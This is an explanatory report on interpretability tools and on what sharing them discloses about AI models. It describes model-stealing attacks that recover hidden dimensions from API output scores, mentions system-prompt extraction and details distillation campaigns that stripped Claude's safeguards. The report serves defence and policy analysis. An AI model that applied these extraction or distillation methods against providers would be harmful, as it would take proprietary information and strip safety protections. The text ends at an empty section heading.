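# What sharing interpretability tools and findings reveals about a developer's models

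## What are interpretability tools, and what does it mean to share them?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Researchers try to find out which concepts a model represents and how it combines them into an answer. Much of this work comes from the companies that build the models, and they publish a good deal of it, including papers, code, and trained tools that anyone can download. Some people who work on AI safety think developers should also deliberately share this work with foreign rivals, as a form of technical cooperation.

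Whether sharing is wise depends on what the recipient learns. The developer of a closed model, one that outsiders can use only through a service, keeps its parameters private and often says little about its size, design or training data. An interpretability paper on such a model describes internals that the developer otherwise hides. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and examine them without permission.

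### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack, it encodes little more than which token is present. At the top, a fixed matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the developer Anthropic published in July 2026, gives this description, and it fits most current language models.

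An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at one layer for one token. The length of the list is the model's hidden dimension, a measure of the model's width. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses two small open-weight models with hidden dimensions of 512 and 1,024. Large models have hidden dimensions of several thousand. A model with 40 layers that reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 40,000 of these lists, and people can't interpret any of them directly.

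Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information from one token's list to another's. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a large set of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming list, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Some neurons in a model respond to a single concept, but many respond to several unrelated ones. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation has been superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A model may need to represent far more concepts than that, and it can fit them in by using directions that overlap. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the overlaps do little harm as long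 as only a few concepts are present at once. But each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so a list of neurons is a poor guide to what the model represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those overlapping directions. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where a feature is a direction that, with luck, responds to one recognisable concept. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, give the standard form. An encoder computes the feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

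$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ numbers, and $f$ is the list of feature strengths, with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ in its simplest version (called ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

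$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. Many recent SAEs penalise the number of active features instead, or fix that number in advance.

A toy example shows the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a dictionary of three features, with directions (1, 0) for apostrophes, (−0.6, 0.8) for legal terms, and (−0.6, −0.8) for the number five. Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so this is a small example of superposition. The encoder uses the same three directions, with offsets of zero, and receives the activation $x$ = (2, 0.2). Multiplying $x$ by each direction gives 2,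 −1.04 and −1.36. The encoder replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves $f$ = (2, 0, 0), so only the apostrophe feature is active. The decoder returns (2, 0), which differs from $x$ by 0.2 in the second coordinate, a squared error of 0.04. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the sparsity penalty is 0.40 and the loss is 0.44.

Adding 2.15 units of "apostrophe" and 0.25 units of "legal term" reconstructs (2, 0.2) exactly. The error is zero, but the penalty is 0.2 × 2.40 = 0.48, so the simpler, slightly wrong description has the lower loss. If $\lambda$ is cut to 0.05, the exact description has the lower loss, at 0.12 compared with 0.14 for the simple one. Real SAEs make the same trade-off across thousands of dimensions, and they lose part of what the model computes as a result.

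Training does not name the features. To label a feature, Cunningham and colleagues collected passages on which it was active, asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common, and then checked how well that description predicted the feature's strength on other text. Results varied a lot. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, where 1 would be perfect correlation, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) add that such a label describes when a feature switches on, but not what it does next. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors, each as long as the hidden dimension, with one in the encoder that reads from the residual stream and one in the decoder that writes into it.

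### The rest of the toolbox

Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This lets researchers follow features from layer to layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model at Anthropic with a transcoder that spans several layers. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts.

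A circuit is a set of linked features or components that carry out one behaviour, and an attribution graph maps such links for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the leftover reconstruction errors; each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. When Ameisen and colleagues prompted their model with the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, the graph linked "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their initial letters, to the completion "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, typically removing nine in ten nodes and losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. The graphs don't show why attention moved information from one place to another.

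A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to detect one property, such as a false claim. It is hard to beat when someone can name the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on activations. They conclude that SAEs are most useful when the researcher does not yet know which concept to look for.

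A lens turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The older "logit lens" applies the model's final scoring matrix directly to the middle layer, as if all layers used the same coordinates, and its output from early layers is mostly uninterpretable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which multiplies the activation by a correction matrix before applying the scoring matrix. Each layer has its own correction matrix, which records how a small change at that layer shifts the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts.

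The newest tools describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. The descriptions can contain false details, though these usually fit the right theme. Related models called activation oracles answer questions about an activation.

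### The dispute over neurons

Researchers built most of these tools because they had given up on interpreting neurons directly. In late 2026, several of them argued that the field had given up too soon. If they are right, anyone with a model's weights already has a workable set of interpretable parts, and a published SAE or transcoder for that model adds less than it seems to.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much early work relied on an image model whose last layer seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also examined the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B,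 counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023 had put the interpretable share of neurons at about 1.7 per cent. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

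In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had also already reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of an open-weight model that sends each token to a few "expert" sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

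In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had looked at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

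inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which takes the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed limit and measures how many neurons 23 open-weight models need to stay within it. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder has on the order of a hundred active features per token. The comparison is loose, since that transcoder reproduced its model far less faithfully, but a description with 286,000 parts is hardly readable, even if each part is clear. In another early reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the findings may depend on the texts in the sample, and would like to see tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model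 must pick up from the prompt. The post also notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results hold for closed models.

The evidence supports the view that the strong activations of individual neurons in open-weight models are mostly readable, but studying neurons can't yet give a complete account of what a large model does with a token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons, with no extra training, steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone with the weights can therefore start work without a released dictionary. A release would save them computing time and labelling, and give them some extra accuracy. The dispute over whether neurons are readable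 matters little for closed models, because outsiders can't access their neurons.

### What a developer can share

"Sharing interpretability" can mean anything from a page of equations to the model itself. In rough order from least to most revealing, a developer can hand over:

1. A method paper. The SAE equations above describe a procedure that anyone can apply to any model whose activations they can read.
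2. Code. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models.
3. Tools trained on open-weight models. Alibaba's SAEs for its Qwen3 models belong here, as do the improved Jacobian lenses that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released with a demonstration on another Qwen model.
4. Written findings about a closed model. Anthropic's July 2026 paper prints what the Jacobian lens showed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the reader gets no means of repeating the measurement on that model.
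5. Feature lists with example texts. A typical page on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, gives a feature's label ("phrases that emphasize duality"), the layer it comes from, the size of the dictionary (16,384) and the text collection behind the examples. That page concerns an open-weight model; a developer could publish the same for a closed one.
6. Dictionaries or probes for a closed model, meaning the trained numbers themselves: the encoder and decoder matrices, or the weights of a classifier.
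7. Raw activations, from which the recipient can train SAEs and probes of their own.
8. Access to the weights, which lets the recipient compute everything above and run or alter the model too.

The order is not strict. A feature list with examples from private training text could reveal more to a rival than the matrices alone. An outsider also cannot use those matrices on new prompts, because the encoder takes activations as input and a commercial service returns text rather than activations.

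Developers often share parts of a single project at different points on the list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Anthropic's closed Claude models and reported what they found, but released code and trained tools for open models only. Competing companies already cooperate at the lower end of the list. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations jointly replicated and extended circuit tracing. They released resources through Neuronpedia, including code and cross-layer transcoders for small open-weight models.

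### Three kinds of disclosure

Model-specific leakage is the disclosure of a fact about one developer's model, such as its size or training data, and it can be incidental. For example, Ameisen and colleagues mention that their model's vocabulary has a special token to mark capital letters, a small design choice they discuss only to explain an oddity in the acronym example.

General insight is knowledge about how neural networks work that helps anyone build or train them, even if they have no interest in the developer's own model. For instance, Anthropic's study of Sonnet 4.5 ends with a new training technique that any laboratory could try on its own systems. When safety research makes models perform better, the gain is called a capability externality.

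Means of misuse are findings or tools that help someone remove a model's safeguards. He et al. looked for the SAE features behind refusals and used them to push Qwen3 models towards refusing. Someone who wanted the models to refuse less would naturally try turning those features down.

A release can carry one of these risks without the others. An SAE trained on a public model reveals no secrets about anyone's closed model, but it may help someone strip the public model's safeguards. A feature list for a closed model may teach a rival something about the developer's data, but an attacker without access to the model's activations cannot use it to amplify or suppress features. A developer loses secrets only through added leakage, meaning information that outsiders could not already have learned by other means. For some closed models, outsiders have learned a surprising amount from the public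 service alone.

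## What can an outsider learn about a closed model without any interpretability release?

The added leakage from an interpretability release is what it reveals minus what outsiders can already find out. The difference is usually a matter of degree. Suppose rivals can estimate a closed model's hidden dimension to within 25%, and a paper then gives it as 8,192. The paper has only replaced a rough figure with an exact one. If the rivals could have obtained the exact figure with $200 worth of queries, the paper has saved them $200 and some effort.

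Anyone with an account can send prompts to a closed model through its API, the interface that lets other programs use the service. They get back text, sometimes with numerical scores, and can time the reply. Outsiders can also read the developer's price list and reports, and a rival can hire the developer's staff.

### How output scores reveal a model's width

In symbols, a language model's final scoring step is:

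$$z = W h$$

Here $h$ is the final activation, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. The matrix $W$ has $d$ columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $z$ is the list of scores, called logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. For instance, the smallest original Llama model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

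An outsider sees neither $W$ nor $h$, but every list of scores is a weighted sum of the $d$ columns of $W$, with the numbers in $h$ as the weights. The lists therefore can't span more than $d$ dimensions, no matter how many prompts the outsider sends.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of six tokens and a hidden dimension of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

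Three prompts lead to the final activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). The outsider sees only the scores:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

Six scores could vary in six independent ways, but row C is twice row A minus row B in every column. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of rows A and B, so the model's hidden dimension is 2.

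A standard calculation called the singular value decomposition can reveal such a pattern in thousands of lists with tens of thousands of numbers each, where nobody could spot it by eye. It finds perpendicular directions along which the lists spread out and measures the spread along each one. These measurements are called the singular values. For the table above, they are about 11.1, 5.3 and 0, and the number of non-zero values is the hidden dimension. With real models, rounding errors turn the zeros into very small numbers, so researchers look for the point where the values suddenly drop.

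### The attacks of 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024) that this works on commercial models. They first tried it on six open-weight models, whose hidden dimensions were known, and for five of them they got the dimension to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

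No commercial service returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API gave the scores of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the score of any token. By raising different tokens into the top five over many queries, the researchers could rebuild the whole list. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that the dimensions they found were correct.

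| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full matrix $W$ only for the two oldest models, ada and babbage, for a total of $16. They extracted no weights from the other three, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the hidden dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models.

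Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at the same time and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which was odd because developers usually choose powers of two for a model's width. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs, which can only raise the count, explained the rest. Since most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, they inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about that many for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time.

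Only the ceiling of about 4,650 in this chain is a measurement. The 4,096 and the 7 billion are inferred from two different habits of model designers. Outsiders can typically make inferences like these from a leaked number. Developers care about small disclosures partly because a rival can use one exact figure to fill in others from general knowledge of how people build models.

The attack reaches only one layer, though. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, that layer has about 410 million parameters, or about 6 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because the computation there is not linear. The scores also don't include a list of the model's training data.

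Even the one layer comes back in unknown coordinates. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h)$$

so the pair $WG$ and $G^{-1}h$ produces exactly the same scores as the original pair. In the toy model, doubling every number in $W$ and halving every activation would leave the table unchanged. An outsider can recover $WG$ but has no means of telling which $G$ is involved. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also describes a way to narrow this down, which *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) takes up. Most models rescale the final activation to a standard length, which places all activations on a sphere. Someone who uses that fact can recover $W$ up to a rotation or reflection. The 2026 paper also looks one layer deeper and finds that the shape of the scores can reveal a bottleneck just beneath the final layer. That is still a long way from reading the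 layer's weights.

Both groups thought a rival could do little with the result. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model, and they also saw a benefit for customers. The space that a model's scores occupy works like a signature, so a customer who tracks it can tell when a provider has quietly changed the model.

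### After providers closed the gap

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The simplest defence is to stop users from adjusting token scores, but customers had good reasons to adjust them, such as keeping unwanted words out of a reply. A provider can also forbid users from adjusting scores and viewing them in the same query, or add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to everyone. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) develops a defence of this last type to conceal the hidden dimension. Providers can instead pad the final layer with fake dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did to make the 768-dimensional GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024.

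Most commercial providers now use a stricter interface, which shows only the score of the token the model produced and no longer lets users adjust scores. The 2024 attacks don't work on this interface. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, found that it still leaks some information. They collect single scores from a very large number of queries until they have enough to apply the same argument about dimensions. They also time the replies, since a deeper or larger model takes longer to start answering.

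On 32 open-weight models, the method's estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. Given an accurate hidden dimension, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens. In 2024 an outsider could get the exact hidden dimension of a GPT-3.5 model for $200. An outsider can still get a rough estimate despite the new defences, but it costs about a thousand times more than the exact answer used to.

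A model's output scores can also reveal some of the information in its activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports classifiers that use only a model's highest output scores to predict properties of the input that the prompt had not asked about. They beat chance with as few as 100 examples, even with only the top 20 scores. Accuracy fell when the classifiers used only what a standard API shows, but many predictions still beat chance. The classifiers are a crude version of the probes that a developer can train on activations, but they don't need access to the activations.

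Some methods need only the text a model produces. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model has to store a fact like the year a particular museum opened, because it can't work it out as it could a sum. If the plausible range is about 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such fact takes up a few parameters, and a model that knows a great many of them must be large.

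Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to score 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size and 86 per cent were within a factor of three. Estimates for closed models have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters represents a range of about 330 billion to 3 trillion. A model that refuses many questions will look smaller than it is.

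*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates only a model's minimum size, using well-known texts the model has memorised. The minimum was valid for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models tested. The study also gives minimum sizes for 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

Li's questions can also help show whether two models are related, because models that give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact probably have a common origin. By counting shared mistakes, Li could distinguish versions that share weights from versions the developer had retrained from scratch. Developers don't always announce whether they retrained a new release from scratch. A provider would find it hard to defend against this method, because a model that stopped answering factual questions would be a worse product.

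Outsiders can also extract system prompts, the hidden instructions that many services place before the user's first message. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial AI services, simple text queries do this reliably, including for models in commercial use. A system prompt shows how a provider wants its model to behave but reveals little about how the model works.

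### Prices, speed, reports and people

A provider has to publish its prices, and anyone can measure how fast its models write. The research group Epoch AI has used both, along with estimates of hardware costs, to work out how large closed models are. Li puts the uncertainty of this approach at a factor of two or more. The cost of running a given model depends on the chips, how many customers' requests the provider processes together, and how coarsely it rounds the weights. A low price may also just mean a thin profit margin. Li still concedes that these estimates are tighter than those based on obscure facts.

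Developers tend to disclose more about what a model can do than about how they built it. In its GPT-4 technical report, which Carlini and colleagues quote, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. System cards, which developers now publish alongside new models, mainly cover test results and safeguards. A published tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens, can reveal something about the text its developer built it from.

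Rivals can also learn about a closed model by hiring its developer's staff. An engineer who changes companies may know the model's exact size, the mix of its training data, and which experiments failed. Contracts may forbid sharing this information, but no change to an API can prevent it. It's hard to say how much knowledge spreads this way, but a baseline that includes only what researchers can measure from outside will understate what a well-connected rival knows and overstate what a release adds.

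### Copying a model's abilities

A rival may not care how a closed model works if it can get its own model to do the same things. *From Models to Services* distinguishes extracting a model's exact parameters from functional imitation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. Such training is usually called distillation, and laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

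In its simplest form, distillation takes a prompt $x$ and the "teacher" model's answer, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the "student" model to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The term inside the sum is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text. The formula includes only that text, not the teacher's width, number of layers or weights, so two teachers with quite different designs would produce the same student if they gave the same answers. The student's developer chooses the student's architecture and learns nothing about the teacher's. Some forms of distillation also match the teacher's internal circuits, but they need access that outsiders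 to a closed model don't have.

American laboratories have complained about unauthorised distillation since early 2025, when OpenAI first drew attention to it. The published numbers have grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories, and gave totals for five of them:

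| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba, which has published SAEs for its own Qwen3 models, ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept Claude's replies as training data. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

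Most of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer. A student model trained on that reasoning has much more to learn from than one trained only on the answers. The laboratories also targeted Claude's skill in coding and in using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

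Anthropic, which made the accusations, has an interest in the matter. It sells the product in question and supports restricting chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. The US government has backed up the main claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names five of the seven laboratories on Anthropic's list and adds StepFun. It describes campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models going back to at least late 2024.

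The advisory also calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but the evidence for this is thinner. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though these came out in August and September 2025. Anthropic has more direct evidence from its own experiments, where distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the student models, which also became more capable in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

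A rival that wants a closed model's coding ability can therefore try to reproduce it directly, and knowing the hidden dimension would hardly help. But none of these methods shows which features a model uses or how circuits link them. Outsiders know almost nothing about either, apart from faint traces in the output scores, so nearly everything in a published study of a closed model's internals is added leakage, though it may or may not be useful to a rival.

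What outsiders can learn also changes as providers restrict their services. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's figure for reasoning text, a 10- to 100-fold reduction. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that it is harder to stop laboratories from buying other people's conversations. But each route that a provider closes makes its other disclosures more informative. In early 2024, a developer who printed a model's hidden dimension in a paper would have told rivals something they could buy for a few hundred dollars. By 2026, the same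 disclosure would give them an exact number that they could otherwise only estimate, and at great expense.

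## What do released dictionaries, transcoders and probes disclose about a model's architecture and size?

A tool that reads a model's activation vectors has to match their length, so its file contains the model's hidden dimension. Without such a file, an outsider may now have to spend six figures on a rough estimate. A single released dictionary or probe would reveal the exact number for free, and a full set of tools would also reveal the number of layers.

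### How to read a tool file

He and colleagues give an SAE's encoder as an $m \times d$ matrix and its decoder as a $d \times m$ matrix, where $m$ is the number of features and $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. The developer chooses $m$, but $d$ comes from the model. A linear probe on raw activations has $d$ weights and one offset. Anthropic's Jacobian lens has a $d \times d$ matrix for each layer.

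Someone who knows how many features a dictionary has can work out the model's hidden dimension from the file size alone. With $m$ features and a hidden dimension of $d$, the dictionary's two matrices contain $2md$ numbers. If a dictionary of 16,384 features takes up 537 megabytes at four bytes per number, it contains about 134 million numbers, and dividing by 2 × 16,384 gives a hidden dimension of 4,096.

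The dimension $d$ is hard to disguise in a dictionary. Rotating the coordinates changes every entry but not $d$. A developer could add fake dimensions full of zeros and then rotate everything, but the thousands of feature directions would still span only $d$ dimensions, and a singular value decomposition would reveal that, as it does with output scores. To hide $d$, the developer would have to fill the fake dimensions with noise. A single probe is easier to disguise, because one vector spans one dimension no matter how many entries it has.

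Some tools disclose more than the hidden dimension, depending on where they attach. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that Google released for its open-weight Gemma 3 models. Some of the SAEs read the output of attention before its final matrix. At that point the activation's length is the number of attention heads (the parallel units that move information between tokens) multiplied by the size of each head, so the file discloses that product. The attention SAEs from He and colleagues attach just after the final matrix, where the length is $d$. A transcoder's file doesn't show how many neurons an MLP has, because the MLP's input and output both have length $d$.

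A recipient can usually find the number of layers in a model by counting the tools. He and colleagues number the layers of their smallest Qwen3 model from 0 to 27, so it has 28. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they released SAEs only for layers 0 to 8, from which a recipient could learn the model's exact width but only that it has at least nine layers. A cross-layer transcoder, the type that Ameisen and colleagues used, normally has as many layers as its model. The one for their 18-layer research model has 17 because the model's first layer has no MLP, so someone who had only the transcoder would count one layer too few.

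### A worked example

Gemma Scope 2 covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs and transcoders on every layer. The files largely show where in a model each tool belongs. On the download page for one model's tools, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the sample code loads each SAE with a configuration record. Its example of a tool's name is "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", which means the residual stream as it enters block 8.

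A much smaller release would also have disclosed the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained extra tools at four depths, which they describe as 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. For the largest model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. In a 62-layer model, those percentages fall at 15.5, 31, 40.3 and 52.7, which round to the layers listed, and no other number of layers fits all four. Publishing both relative depths and layer numbers can therefore disclose the total, although either is fairly harmless alone.

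A standard rule turns width and depth into an estimate of size. In the classic design, attention has four matrices of $d \times d$. The MLP has one matrix that expands the activation to $4d$ numbers and another that shrinks it back, which adds $8d^2$. With $L$ layers, the number of parameters is roughly:

$$N \approx L\,(4d^2 + 8d^2) = 12\,L\,d^2$$

The rule works well for GPT-2 Small, an open-weight model. OpenAI released a full set of SAEs for it alongside *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The model has 12 layers and a hidden dimension of 768, so the rule gives 85 million parameters, while the actual count is 124 million. Nearly all of the difference is the table that turns the model's 50,257 tokens into activations, which has 768 numbers for each token, or 39 million.

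For the largest Gemma 3 model, $d$ is 5,376 and $L$ is 62:

$$12 \times 62 \times 5{,}376^2 \approx 21.5 \text{ billion}$$

The estimate is 20 per cent below the published 27 billion parameters. The token table accounts for about 1.4 billion of the gap. Most of the rest comes from Gemma's MLPs, which have three large matrices where the rule assumes two, although its attention matrices are somewhat smaller than the rule assumes. A rival who knew common design choices could correct for much of this. Even uncorrected, the estimate is far more accurate than Li's method of asking a closed model about obscure facts, which gives its size to within a factor of three.

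The rule underestimates the size of mixture-of-experts models because it counts one MLP per layer, and each expert is a separate MLP. For a model with 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and ordinary MLPs, the rule gives 6.4 billion parameters. If each layer instead has 8 experts of the usual size and each token uses two, the model has 36.5 billion parameters, of which 10.7 billion are active for any one token. With 64 experts, the total rises to 277 billion, with 10.7 billion still active. SAEs and transcoders for the three models could have identical shapes, because the experts' combined output still has 4,096 numbers. A recipient could learn the number of experts from a tool file only if the tool were attached to the router, which selects the experts for each token.

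### What the studies of closed models left out

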